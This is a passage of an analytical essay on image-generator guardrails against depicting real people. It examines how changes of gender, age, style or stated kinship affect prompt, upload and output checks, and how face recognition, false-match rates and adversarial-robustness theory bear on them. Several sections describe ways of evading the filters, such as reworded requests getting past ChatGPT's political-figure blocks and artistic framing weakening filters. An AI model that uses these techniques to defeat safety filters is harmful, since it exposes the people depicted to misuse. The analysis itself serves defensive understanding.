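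A guardrail doesn't automatically receive this information. A prompt check that reads only text never gets the numbers that encode the face, and an output check has to identify the person again from the finished picture. A provider can partly fix this by giving the guardrail the same photograph the generator uses, as OpenAI does when it analyzes an upload and a request together.

### A different gender

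Gender helps narrow down who a person might be. A prompt check that infers identity from descriptions may not connect a description of a woman with a male senator, and a vision model asked to name the woman in a picture is unlikely to name him. The generator can still keep the proportions that distinguish his face from other men's. A gender change may also affect how the guardrail judges the scene. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that some editing filters treat men and women differently, and that moderation software and the generator can interpret the same picture as showing different people.

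The upload check is best able to catch this change because it examines the unaltered face. If the user typed the senator's name instead, the prompt check can still look for the name.

An upload check can also be too strict. *VisualErase* (2026) describes asking a GPT-based image service to remove the identity from a face, in order to build training pictures for concept erasure. The service rejected the request at the input stage under its public-figure category, even though a successful edit would have made the person unrecognizable, with I(Tx) different from I(x). The guardrail may have checked only the original photograph, not the requested result. Such a check would be hard to defeat with a change of gender or age, but it would also be useless for anyone who wants to anonymize a picture.

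### A different age

An older or younger face may no longer resemble the reference photographs, if the guardrail has any. Age can also determine which rule applies. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini's image generation lists separate filter categories for children and celebrities, each with one check on the request and another on the picture. If a user asks for a famous adult as a realistic eight-year-old, the child filter may stop the picture even when the celebrity filter fails to recognize the face, unless the customer's settings allow pictures of children. There is no comparable second filter for a picture of the same person at eighty.

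The generator keeps more of the face in some edits than in others. A journalist for Digital Camera World asked Gemini for self-portraits at 70 and as a teenager. She found the older woman's nose and eyes plausible, but thought the teenager looked "more like a younger sister than myself". This is one person's opinion of her own face, but if other viewers agreed, only the older portrait would satisfy I(Tx) = I(x), and allowing the teenage one would not be a failure.

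As with gender, the earlier checks can use a name or an uploaded photograph if the request includes one. An output check would benefit from reference pictures taken at several ages, where they exist.

### A different style

According to the same documentation, Google's celebrity filter detects "a photorealistic representation of a celebrity". Taken literally, that description doesn't cover cartoons, including the one of the gardener. The documentation doesn't describe how the filter performs, so the filter may also stop some drawings.

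A style change removes the photographic texture and color that an image filter may rely on, while the generator keeps the shape of the person's features. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) lists artistic framing among the things that weaken both prompt and image filters.

A request for a drawing of a named person still contains the name, so the prompt check should be the least affected. An output check can also cover drawings if its developers intend it to. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, and instructed them to include stylized and altered depictions. The test used nearly 15,000 images of celebrities, fictional characters and logos, including synthetic pictures in cartoon style. The best model was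 correct about whether an image contained a celebrity, character or logo in 67.7% of cases. When it correctly detected one, it also gave the right name 89.6% of the time. Hoag and colleagues describe this model as good but not excellent, and they don't report separate results for drawings of real people.

### An invented relative

A request for an older, female or cartoon version of a senator is still a request for the senator. A request for a relative, such as the senator's brother, is different because its stated subject is another person, who may not exist. A guardrail that checks whether the stated subject is on its list will find no match. If the generator still draws the senator's face, viewers will recognize it.

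An image generator can memorize the face that goes with a name. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave four diffusion models the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, along with slightly altered versions that seldom belonged to anyone famous. They generated four pictures per name and compared the faces using face embeddings. A name whose face the model had memorized tended to produce the same face each time, while an unfamiliar name produced varied, invented faces that fitted the gender or ethnicity the name suggested. For the more famous half of the list, software could tell real names from altered ones with 90% accuracy in the model where the difference was clearest, without using any photograph of the person.

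The training data contains no photographs of a senator's invented brother, so the brother's name alone should produce a stranger. If he looks like the senator, the likeness most likely came from something else in the request, such as the senator's name, a description of him or his photograph. A prompt check or upload check could detect this if it looked for every real person the request refers to, not just the stated subject. But it couldn't simply block every request that mentions a famous person's family, because the senator may have a real brother who looks different, and a novelist may want to illustrate a fictional one.

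The output check is therefore especially important for kinship, because it can be applied to the face regardless of the label. In Katje's forum thread *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, a user described uploading a photograph of a friend seen from behind and asking Google's software to turn her around and invent a face. The result looked like Jennifer Lawrence, and the software then refused to process the image, although nobody had named the actress. Such a check can also block users who aren't trying to depict a real celebrity, as it did here, where the user only wanted a face for the friend.

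The evidence that stated kinship defeats a guardrail is thin. An informal report from late 2025 described it for one Google image model but gave no success rate. The closest systematic measurement concerns invented people. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (2026) examined whether AI-generated pictures of imagined twins could help train face-recognition software. In ChatGPT's pictures, the distances between two images of the same twin were mostly in the range found for real twins. The distances between images of different twins covered practically the same range, so the software could not reliably tell the twins apart. Grok's pictures also overlapped, but they didn't keep even one twin's face consistent. The ChatGPT result suggests that a generator asked for a close relative may simply reuse a face. However, twins are supposed to look alike, so a request for a cousin might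 turn out differently, and the study didn't involve a guardrail.

### Vague requests and exact ones

To keep I(x) constant, a request must contain enough information for the generator to draw one particular person. The same information is available to the guardrail, which makes the guardrail hard to get around.

When too little information about a person reaches the generator, the picture can lose that person's face, as happened with an older version of DALL·E. The GDELT Project's *Generative Image AI* reports that OpenAI's service answered requests for named politicians with pictures of generic ones. Donald Trump became a middle-aged man with a distinctive hairstyle, Joe Biden became a tired older man, and Barack and Michelle Obama became white. The pictures kept the politicians' gender and approximate age but not their faces, which is the reverse of an identity-preserving transformation.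 This satisfies a rule against depicting these people, although the article raises the concern that viewers who don't know a leader's face might mistake the substitute for the real one.

In *PC2*, Choi, Seo and colleagues (2026) report the same dilemma in a study of ChatGPT and political figures. When they described a politician in general terms, the generator drew an anonymous man. When they added enough detail to preserve the likeness, the guardrail identified the politician and blocked the request. Even so, while ChatGPT blocked all 240 of their plainly worded requests for politically sensitive pictures, up to 86% of reworded versions succeeded. Five people judged the results and counted a picture as a success only if the politician was recognizable and the sensitive content remained.

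In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues measured the dilemma more broadly by giving 14 generators requests that either named a celebrity, character or logo or only described its appearance. Three of the generators, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused nearly every request that named a celebrity or character. Across all 14, descriptions of celebrities produced a recognizable celebrity only 7% to 8% of the time on average. With Amazon's Titan Image G2, longer descriptions mainly led to more refusals. It refused 18% of celebrity descriptions of about 30 words and 39% of those twice as long, while the share that produced a recognizable celebrity rose only from 4% to 5%.

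The other generators don't show the same pattern. Across all 14, the average refusal rate for celebrity descriptions was 6% at both lengths. A language model wrote the descriptions, and some were so generic that they might have fitted many people, which could explain why so few celebrities appeared. Providers may also have removed celebrities from the training data. A more exact description can therefore make refusal more likely, but this depends on whether the guardrail can identify the person from it.

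A user who uploads a photograph doesn't have to describe the likeness, so the text can stay vague and the generated image can still show the person's face. But the photograph is better evidence of the likeness than any description, provided that the guardrail examines it.

### Judging the face and the scene separately

Choi and colleagues' requests combined a real politician with a sensitive symbol, gesture or slogan, so a guardrail had to recognize both.

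A simpler kind of rule blocks a picture if it meets any one of several conditions, so it can still work when a detector misses one. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes a policy for stock photographs that blocks pictures containing a celebrity's face, a brand logo, a copyrighted character or a counterfeit product. If a detector misses the face, a logo on the person's shirt may still get the picture blocked.

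A combined rule misses a picture when either detector fails. Suppose one detector recognizes the senator in 90% of forbidden pictures and another recognizes the forbidden scene in 90%. If their errors are independent, the guardrail catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pictures. If changing the senator's age reduces recognition to 50%, the guardrail catches only 45%, even though the scene detector works as well as before. A ban on nudity for everyone would not have this problem, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the senator.

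Even accurate detectors for each part may fail to grasp why the combination is forbidden. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, studied pairs of harmless things that become harmful together, such as a syringe and white powder. They write F(v) = 1 if v is safe and 0 if it is not. For two concepts v₁ and v₂ and a generator G, the problem cases are those where

F(v₁) = 1, F(v₂) = 1 and F(G(v₁ ⊕ v₂)) = 0

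with ⊕ standing for the combination of the two in one picture. The best filter that looked only at images found 53% of the harmful pictures. Training on such pairs helped: one detector went from finding 21% to 91% when the test used pairs it had already encountered, but it found only 68% when the pairs were new. Zhang and colleagues tested objects and scenes and no real people. Still, a provider that trains a filter on one politician in a few forbidden situations should expect a similar drop when the situation is new.

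Choi and colleagues found both weaknesses in LlavaGuard, an open-source image filter. It flagged 33 of 207 politically sensitive pictures of real politicians, usually because of a symbol or text in the picture. After they added a written policy explaining that a political figure in a sensitive context was itself a reason to block, it flagged 99 of them and one of 207 harmless pictures of politicians. It still missed more than half of the sensitive pictures, partly because it didn't recognize the people and routinely described heads of state as "a man in a suit".

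Combining this filter with a check on the request's text reduced the success rate of the reworded requests from 86% to 11.67%. The filter stopped 16 of the 44 requests that had passed the text check. But the researchers wrote all the requests before they built the defense, so someone who knew about it might get more requests through. They also tested rewording rather than changes of gender, age, style or kinship. The filter has trouble recognizing even unaltered politicians, and this would probably matter more against those changes.

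## Does face recognition see through these changes?

Face recognition software is designed to identify people, which the filter that described heads of state as "a man in a suit" could not do. A provider could compute a face embedding, a list of numbers that describes a face, for every picture its generator makes. It could then compare that embedding with those of all protected people and block the picture if any similarity score exceeded the match threshold. This check doesn't use the prompt, so a false description there can't affect the comparison. But it works only if the transformed face still scores above the threshold against an ordinary photograph of the same person.

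Researchers test this in two ways. In an identification test, the software ranks a gallery of known people by similarity to a new picture, and it succeeds if the right person comes first. In a verification test, it succeeds only if the score for the right person exceeds a threshold. A guardrail needs a threshold because someone in the gallery will always rank first, even though most faces a generator draws belong to nobody in the gallery.

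A test that ranks candidates can lead to the opposite conclusion from one that applies a score threshold. In *MagNet*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2021) used the phone app FaceApp to change the apparent gender or age of people in photographs, then ran a commercial recognition system on the results. The system ranked the right person first for more than 99% of unaltered photographs and for only 2 to 3% fewer of the altered ones. Its match scores fell much further, in the paper's examples from as high as 0.999 to 0.397 after a gender change and to 0.187 after an age change. The right person was still the closest match in a small gallery, but a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed both pictures.

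### Matching across gender

Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested gender swaps against a threshold. They used a Glasgow database with two photographs each of 132 women and 170 men, taken with different cameras. Software computed an average male face and an average female face from 179 marked points, then added the difference between them, in both shape and color, to one photograph of each pair. This is the gender shift described earlier, at a strength of 120%, and it keeps whatever distinguishes a face from the average for its sex.

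Hancock and colleagues then tested whether six commercial systems would match the altered photograph to a different, unaltered photograph of the same person. They ran the tests in July and August 2019, using each manufacturer's recommended threshold. The systems came from Amazon, Microsoft and four smaller companies, but the results list them only by number. The last column of the table shows how often each system matched unaltered pairs in a difficult test using photographs of male models who look very different from one shoot to the next.

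| System | Men made to look female: matched | Women made to look male: matched | Unaltered photographs of models: matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 88.6% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 91.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 42.9% | 30.3% | 75.6% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 93.3% |

Five of the six systems matched nearly all the swapped faces. System 5 did not, but its recommended threshold was so strict that it also rejected a quarter of the unaltered models. The results for men may be slightly too high, because one company's gender classifier still labeled 41 of the 170 altered men as male, including some with beards.

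The systems that recognized the most true pairs in ordinary tests also tended to match the most swapped faces (rank correlation 0.93, but across only six systems). Hancock and colleagues note that these networks are trained to ignore whatever varies between pictures of one person, and the networks that do this best apparently ignore a change of sex as well. But they don't ignore every change. When the researchers shifted White faces toward an average Black face, the systems matched between 0% and 76% of them.

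The paper's title calls this behavior non-human-like, because a human observer would supposedly reject the swapped pairs immediately. Hancock and colleagues didn't show those pairs to anyone. They cite an earlier experiment in which people judged two unfamiliar faces to be more different when one looked male and the other female. But the Max Planck experiments suggest that people who know a face can still recognize it after a good deal of change in its apparent gender, and those are the people whose recognition matters for an identity-based rule. The software may therefore respond to gender changes more like a politician's constituents than like a stranger comparing two photographs. Hancock and colleagues mention that developers could add a rule that two faces of different apparent sex never match. In a guardrail, that rule would let gender swaps through, because the software would no longer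 match the altered face to the real person.

A more recent result suggests that newer networks also keep gender and identity partly separate. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, changed the gender information in face embeddings instead of in pictures. They tested two widely used recognition networks, ArcFace and AdaFace, with 500 faces for each direction of change. The altered embedding still counted as the same person more than 99% of the time, at a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000. The alteration also changed a gender classifier's result in 52% to 81% of cases. The test was easier than a guardrail's task, because it compared each altered embedding with its original and not with a second photograph.

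Older software often failed to recognize people after hormone therapy. *Investigating the Periocular-Based Face Recognition Across Gender Transformation* (2014) used YouTube videos of 38 people who had documented their treatment over several months to three years. Two commercial systems ranked the right person first only 29% and 37% of the time, according to Alonso-Fernandez and Bigun's *Periocular Biometrics* (2023), a review of recognition from the area around the eyes. A method that used only that area reached 58%. The software in *Robust Transgender Face Recognition*, by Kumar, Raghavendra and colleagues, later reached 82%, but it had to choose among only 13 people and had been trained on pictures of the same 13.

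These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both studies used hand-designed image features for their own methods, the videos were often of poor quality, and the people were getting older. Karl Ricanek, who built the dataset, has continued to warn that hormone therapy can change a face enough to fool AI, according to Biometric Update's *Days of facial recognition discussions uncover a tricky future for policymakers*. Hancock and colleagues don't know whether their digital swaps resemble the effects of treatment. A provider worried about gender-swapped pictures should therefore give more weight to the digital experiments, which suggest that a good matcher with a sensible threshold would catch most such pictures.

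### Matching across age

Software can match a face across adolescence if it has been trained to. *Identity Document to Selfie Face Matching Across Adolescence* (2019) compared selfies with older photographs from identity documents. After further training on this kind of comparison, a version of ArcFace accepted 99.35% of pairs that showed the same person for males and 98.78% for females. The students did far worse, recognizing 27% of familiar celebrities from early photographs, but they had to name the person, while the software only had to compare two pictures.

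That result is seven years old and concerns real aging, whereas a generated childhood picture is only an estimate of how the person looked. The generator starts from the adult face, which should help the software match the two, but it may also produce a smaller jaw or wider eyes than the person ever had. The low score of 0.187 in Agarwal and colleagues' example shows how badly an artificial age change can affect a matcher without special training.

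Tiwari, Sethia and colleagues (2024), in *FaceFilterSense*, had more encouraging results with a filter that makes adults look like children. They applied ten filters to photographs of 102 people and measured how far each filter moved a face, treating a distance above 0.75 as a failure to match. The child filter moved faces by 0.51 on average and a gender-reversal filter by 0.58. But they measured these distances with their own network, which they had trained on the same 102 people, including filtered pictures of them. A provider's matcher would not have had that training. Three standard networks identified only 70% to 84% of the filtered faces, and the paper doesn't break those figures down by filter.

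It is also hard to tell how much of a drop in score comes from age itself. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) notes that one transformation can change several attributes together, such as age and hair color. It therefore measures how stable an embedding is under changes to a whole set of attributes, which also shows which attributes the network has entangled. A guardrail developer could similarly compare an aged face with gray hair to an equally aged face with its original hair color.

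Just passing a photograph through a generator lowers its similarity score. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) measured faces' similarity to the original across four successive edits of hair, accessories and pose, none meant to change the person's identity. Similarity fell with every edit, and it fell most at the first, when a generated picture replaced the real photograph. Hancock and colleagues altered real photographs by shifting their shape and color, so their match rates are probably higher than a guardrail would achieve on the output of a modern generator.

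For age changes, the evidence favors a face matcher trained on wide age gaps over an off-the-shelf one. Reference pictures from several ages would also help, but they exist mainly for people who have been photographed in public for decades, and no photograph can show a person at an age they haven't reached.

### Matching across style

What matters most about a change of style is whether it moves the features of the face. Ozturk, Conwill and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for the Study of the Effects of Facial Filters*, applied 125 filters from Instagram, Snapchat and the Chinese apps Meitu and Pitu to 3,000 photographs of 1,000 people. They compared the filtered pictures with unfiltered ones and measured how well the scores for pairs showing the same person stood apart from those for pairs showing different people:

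d′ = (μ_same − μ_different) / √((σ²_same + σ²_different) / 2)

In this formula, μ is the average score and σ is the spread of the scores, so a higher d′ means fewer mistakes at a well-chosen threshold. AdaFace, the best of the five networks tested, had a d′ of 12.66 on unfiltered photographs. Its average d′ was 12.06 with the five mildest Instagram filters, some of which changed color tones but not the shape of the face. It fell to 4.59 with the five most damaging filters, which all warped the face drastically.

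With these five, AdaFace missed about 22% of true pairs at a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons, and about 39% at one in 100,000. The paper prints these rates as 0.217% and 0.393%, but the percent signs are almost certainly a mistake, because a d′ of 4.59 with bell-shaped score distributions implies roughly 19% and 37%. With the same correction, the miss rates for the five worst Snapchat filters were 76% and 85%.

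Much of this damage was reversible. Ozturk and colleagues trained a simple correction for each filter, which moved the embedding of a filtered face back toward that of the original. On people not used in training, the corrections cut misses for the worst Instagram filters from 22% to 1.5% at the looser of the two thresholds, but for the worst Snapchat filters only from 76% to 39%. A provider could prepare corrections for a few popular styles, but people can ask an image generator for any style, so some styles would always lack a correction.

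These filters altered photographs rather than turning them into true drawings. The closest test of drawings is a cartoon filter in Tiwari and colleagues' study, which moved faces by 0.62 on average. That is more than the gender filter moved them but below the study's limit of 0.75. The network that measured this had again been trained on the people in the photographs.

Caricature is probably where software and human viewers differ most. It warps the face, which hurts the software more than any other change, yet people can still recognize a well-drawn caricature. An ink portrait with accurate proportions should be easier for the software to match because it keeps the geometry. But ink also removes skin texture and much of the shading, and we can't judge the effect of that loss from a filter that only changes colors. It is therefore uncertain whether the software would match the cartoon on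 the gardener's birthday card, and the result may depend on how much the generator exaggerated her features.

Training a similarity measure on human judgments could narrow the gap. *AlignFace* (2026) does this with a study in which people compared edited faces. Each source photograph had two edited versions that differed from it in 3 to 15 facial attributes. Many of the edits were subtle, like those used in portrait retouching, so a measure built this way would still need testing on cartoons and large age changes.

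### Relatives and look-alikes

Face recognition is most useful when a user presents the subject as somebody's relative, because the label doesn't affect the score. But a senator may have a real brother, and the software may wrongly match their faces.

Hancock and colleagues tested face recognition on look-alikes, using two Dutch television presenters chosen for their similar appearance. Half of the 96 pairs showed two different women, either both presenters or one presenter and a similar-looking third woman. The six systems wrongly matched between 0% and 17% of these pairs, while 60 human participants wrongly matched 25%. Some systems avoided false matches by being too strict. For example, System 5 wrongly matched 2% of the look-alike pairs but recognized only 35% of the pairs that showed the same woman.

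System 1 did better, recognizing 98% of the true pairs and rejecting every look-alike, although it had also matched nearly every gender-swapped face. One system can therefore both match gender-swapped faces and tell similar women apart. However, 48 pairs of look-alikes are far too few to show whether errors occur once in a thousand comparisons or once in a million.

Published false-match rates can also understate how often face recognition mistakes one relative for another. Ozturk and colleagues made sure that no two of their 1,000 people were twins, a sensible choice for a study of filters. Their error rates describe comparisons between mostly unrelated people, and siblings could produce false matches much more often.

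Identical twins are an extreme case. Alonso-Fernandez and Bigun list a 98% success rate at identifying people in a collection of twins' photographs from the area around the eyes alone. This was an identification test, so the software only had to score the right person above everyone else. A guardrail might have just one twin in its gallery, and the other twin's face could exceed the threshold even if it would have ranked second in that test. In the 2026 study of imagined twins, recognition software couldn't reliably separate the two faces ChatGPT had drawn. If a protected person has an identical twin, the output check will probably block many pictures of the twin.

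### Ten thousand people and ten million pictures

An invented example shows how many innocent pictures a provider would block by lowering the match threshold to catch more of the aged, warped and cartoon faces. Suppose that a service makes 10 million pictures a day with one face in each, and compares every face with 10,000 protected people. The false-match rate is one in a million per comparison, and the errors are independent. The chance that an innocent face matches at least one protected person is then

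1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. The service would wrongly flag roughly 100,000 pictures a day. A rate of one in a million is already strict, since George and colleagues put the usual range for real deployments at between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

If the provider loosens the threshold until the false-match rate is one in 100,000, the calculation becomes

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

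so the service would flag 9.5% of innocent faces, or about 950,000 pictures a day.

Suppose also that 20,000 of the 10 million pictures show a protected person with a changed age or style. If the strict threshold catches half of them and the loose one catches 80%, the loose one correctly blocks 6,000 more pictures a day but wrongly blocks about 850,000 more. That is around 140 additional wrongly blocked pictures for each additional correctly blocked one.

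Adding reference photographs increases the number of false matches. With three pictures of each of 10,000 protected people, taken at different ages, each face would need 30,000 comparisons. If one comparison in a million gave a false match, up to 3% of innocent faces would be flagged, though the true figure would be lower because the three pictures of each person resemble each other. Some users would also be affected more than others. A woman who looks like a protected actress could find her own portraits blocked repeatedly.

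A provider can reduce false blocks by comparing fewer faces. If the request or the upload already points to one person, the software can compare the face with that person alone. Even if all 10 million pictures involved such a comparison, a false-match rate of one in a million would produce only about ten false matches a day. If a rule forbids only certain scenes, a false match matters only when the picture also shows a forbidden scene. If one innocent picture in a hundred does, the 100,000 false blocks shrink to about 1,000. But both methods depend on other parts of the guardrail. A request that describes an invented relative may not point to anyone on the list, and the scene detector can make mistakes.

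### The cost of keeping a gallery

The provider must also store biometric data on everyone it protects. George and colleagues note that researchers have reconstructed faces from stored embeddings, so the gallery isn't harmless even if the provider deletes the photographs and keeps only the embeddings. Anyone who stole it might recover recognizable faces, along with a list of people who had asked not to appear in AI pictures.

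Ricanek's hormone-therapy dataset shows how the owner of a collection of faces can lose control of it. The people in its videos had documented a medical treatment, and some of them had never agreed to help train face recognition. Ricanek said in 2017 that he had tried to get their consent but couldn't reach all of them, and that he shared only links to the videos. Os Keyes and Jeanie Austin later found that the dataset contained more than links and remained available for download until April 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Prominent facial recognition researcher scraped videos of trans people left dataset exposed*.

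Privacy law may prevent a provider from building the check. George and colleagues, who work for the identity-verification company Persona, write that many organizations can't use face recognition because of laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act, industry requirements, or their own policies. Some sectors require additional consent and oversight for biometrics. If a gallery contained only people who signed up for protection, the provider would have their consent. But the software would also have to analyze the faces of everyone else in users' pictures, including friends and relatives who never dealt with the provider.

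A general-purpose image network would raise fewer legal problems than face recognition software, since its developers didn't train it to identify people, but it is much worse at matching faces. George and colleagues gave several networks one reference picture per person and set the threshold to allow about one false match in 10,000. On one dataset, ArcFace recognized 92% of true pairs, while CLIP, a network that relates images to text, recognized 18%. On another dataset, the figures were 89% and 1%. A provider that wants reliable matching therefore needs software built to identify faces, which these privacy rules restrict.

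A gallery also protects only the people in it. A private individual whose former partner uploads her photograph is unlikely to have registered in advance, and registering would mean giving her biometric data to every company whose generator he might use. For some rules, the provider can do without a gallery by comparing the generated face with the uploaded photograph and then deleting both embeddings. The comparison doesn't identify her, but it can show that both pictures have the same face, which is enough to enforce a ban on undressing real people. The provider would still need a legal basis for processing biometric data, but it would make only one comparison per face.

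## How do these changes compare with adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although the correct answer hasn't changed. In a well-known demonstration, slight changes to the pixels of a panda photograph make a classifier label it a gibbon, while people still see a panda. A gender-swapped picture of a senator that gets past a guardrail looks similar, because the correct verdict is still "block" but the software allows it.

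Researchers usually keep the change small so that the correct answer clearly stays the same. They choose how to measure the change, such as by the largest difference in any single pixel, and set a limit called ε (epsilon). *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that small changes still mislead production vision-language models, even about who is in a picture. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) completely replaced one model's description in 38% of image pairs, with changes of at most 1.6% of the brightness range.

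### Too sensitive or too invariant

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described a complementary failure, in which the correct answer changes and the model's answer does not. They compare the model's decision D(x) about an input x with o(x), the answer of an oracle, meaning a source of correct answers such as a human judge. Suppose the model is right about x, and somebody then turns x into x*. In a *perturbation-based adversarial example*,

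o(x*) = o(x) and D(x*) ≠ D(x)

so the model has reacted to a change that doesn't matter. In an *invariance-based adversarial example*,

o(x*) ≠ o(x) and D(x*) = D(x)

so the model has missed a change that does matter. *Invariance* means giving the same verdict before and after a change, and it is *excessive* when the change has altered the correct answer.

To demonstrate excessive invariance, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as common networks of the time. It turned each picture into a long list of numbers but used only 1,000 of them to choose the category. It could also run backward, turning numbers into a picture. The team combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the unused numbers from another. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same category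 probabilities as the first. An ordinary network had nearly the same weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the standard training method, which rewards a network for finding enough clues to name the category but not for using all of them.

For a guardrail, D is the verdict g defined earlier, and o is the verdict the rule requires, given whom viewers recognize. If a provider bans all pictures of a senator, a guardrail that passes a recognizable gender-swapped version makes a perturbation-based error. Blocking a picture of a stranger or the senator's real brother as if it showed the senator is an invariance-based error. The image service that refused to remove the identity from a face may have made this second kind of error.

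Whether a failure is perturbation-based or invariance-based depends on the starting picture, as Jacobsen and colleagues note for changes of unlimited size. If someone alters an allowed picture of an unknown woman until viewers recognize the senator in it, and the guardrail still allows it, the guardrail has missed a change that matters. The same finished picture is a perturbation-based failure when compared with the senator's portrait and an invariance-based one when compared with the stranger's. A developer starting from the portrait would make the guardrail ignore gender, while one starting from the stranger's picture would make it more sensitive to the features that identify the senator.

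### Changed digits and a certified model

Making a model ignore changes has a drawback. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured it with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images, because it was the only image task on which researchers had made models strongly robust. One model came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, it would keep giving the original label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

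That guarantee is useful only if changes of this size never turn one digit into another. To test this, the researchers wrote a program that searched for a similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. The program then adjusted the original's pixel values toward that picture as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced a limit.

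Forty people labeled the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 untouched digits, so they were reliable judges. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4, 37% of the program's alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. With a limit of 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%. Another version of the program instead limited how many pixels could change. It succeeded with 55% of the digits, and its successful alterations changed about 26 pixels on average.

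The certified model gave the original label for 96% of the program's digits at the 0.4 limit, so its labels matched the human labelers' on only 63%. On the handmade digits they matched 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed a wrong answer whenever a digit had been changed into a different one.

Other defenses had the same problem. In the next table, which uses the 0.3 limit, the middle column shows how often each model kept the correct label under an ordinary adversarial attack. The last column shows how often the model's label matched the one people gave to digits that had really changed. ABS and Binary-ABS are published defenses, and adversarial training means training a model on attacked pictures.

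| Model | Correct under an ordinary attack | Agrees with people on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 92% | 0% |

The last column is based on few digits, because people relabeled only about a quarter of the digits or fewer at this limit. Even the undefended model agreed with people just a third of the time, so the defenses made an existing weakness worse. But the pattern also held in a larger series of models, where those that had learned to withstand bigger changes agreed with people less often about changed digits.

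### Why no limit is safe

Tramèr and colleagues give a general argument for why this happens. They call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same correct answer are closer to x than any input with a different one:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever o(x₁) = o(x) and o(x₂) ≠ o(x)

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to x that alters the correct answer. If the distance is misaligned, some input x₁ can have the same correct answer as x but lie farther away than ε*(x). The developer has to choose how far from x the model should keep its answer, and no limit guarantees the right answer for both x₁ and the closer input whose correct answer is different. If the limit is below ε*(x), the training doesn't cover x₁, and the model may get it wrong. If the limit is above ε*(x), the training also covers the closer input, and a model that has learned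 to keep its answer will get that input wrong.

A better distance would solve the problem, but finding a perfectly aligned one is as hard as classifying the pictures. Anyone who had it could store one example of each digit and correctly label every new picture by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could set the distance to 0 for two pictures of the same digit and to 1 for two pictures of different digits.

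Ordinary tests can miss excessive invariance if the test data contain a misleading clue that is hard to alter. Tramèr and colleagues proved this for an artificial task in which the correct answer depends on one feature, but a second feature nearly always matches it in the training and test data. A model that uses only the second feature scores almost perfectly. Changes of up to 0.99 can't alter the model's answer, even though a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature is enough to alter the correct answer. A politician's usual hairstyle and suit could be such a clue for a guardrail if they appeared in all the pictures used to train and test it.

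### The senator's sister

Suppose a simple guardrail represents each face as four numbers between 0 and 1, and blocks any picture within a straight-line distance of 0.15 from a senator's reference photograph. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Picture | Nose width | Eye spacing | Apparent age | Apparent gender | Distance using all four | Distance using nose and eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
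| Senator, reference | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Senator, poor light | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Senator, gender swapped | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| His younger sister | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Unrelated man | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

When the guardrail uses all four numbers, it misses the gender-swapped senator, whose distance is 1.00. The distance is misaligned, because an unrelated man with a different nose, eyes and age is closer to the original senator, at 0.94. Raising the limit far enough to catch the altered senator would also block the unrelated man.

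The developer might therefore make the guardrail ignore age and gender. It then catches the gender-swapped picture and allows the unrelated man, but it blocks the sister, whose distance from her brother falls from 1.02 to 0.07 because age and gender accounted for most of it. With a limit of 0.05, the guardrail would allow her pictures but miss the senator's own photograph in poor light.

Ignoring information can also cause both kinds of failure at once. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier that labeled points as lying on an inner or an outer sphere in a space with 500 coordinates. It used each point's distance from the center but ignored 10 of the coordinates when calculating it. It was right nearly 100% of the time on ordinary test points. But moving a point along the outer sphere,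 so that more of its distance lay in the ignored coordinates, could make the classifier place it on the inner sphere. Changing only the ignored coordinates could also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer.

The same paper describes an extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same answer. It is perfectly robust because no change to an input can alter its answer, but it is useless. A guardrail that blocks every picture would be robust in the same way.

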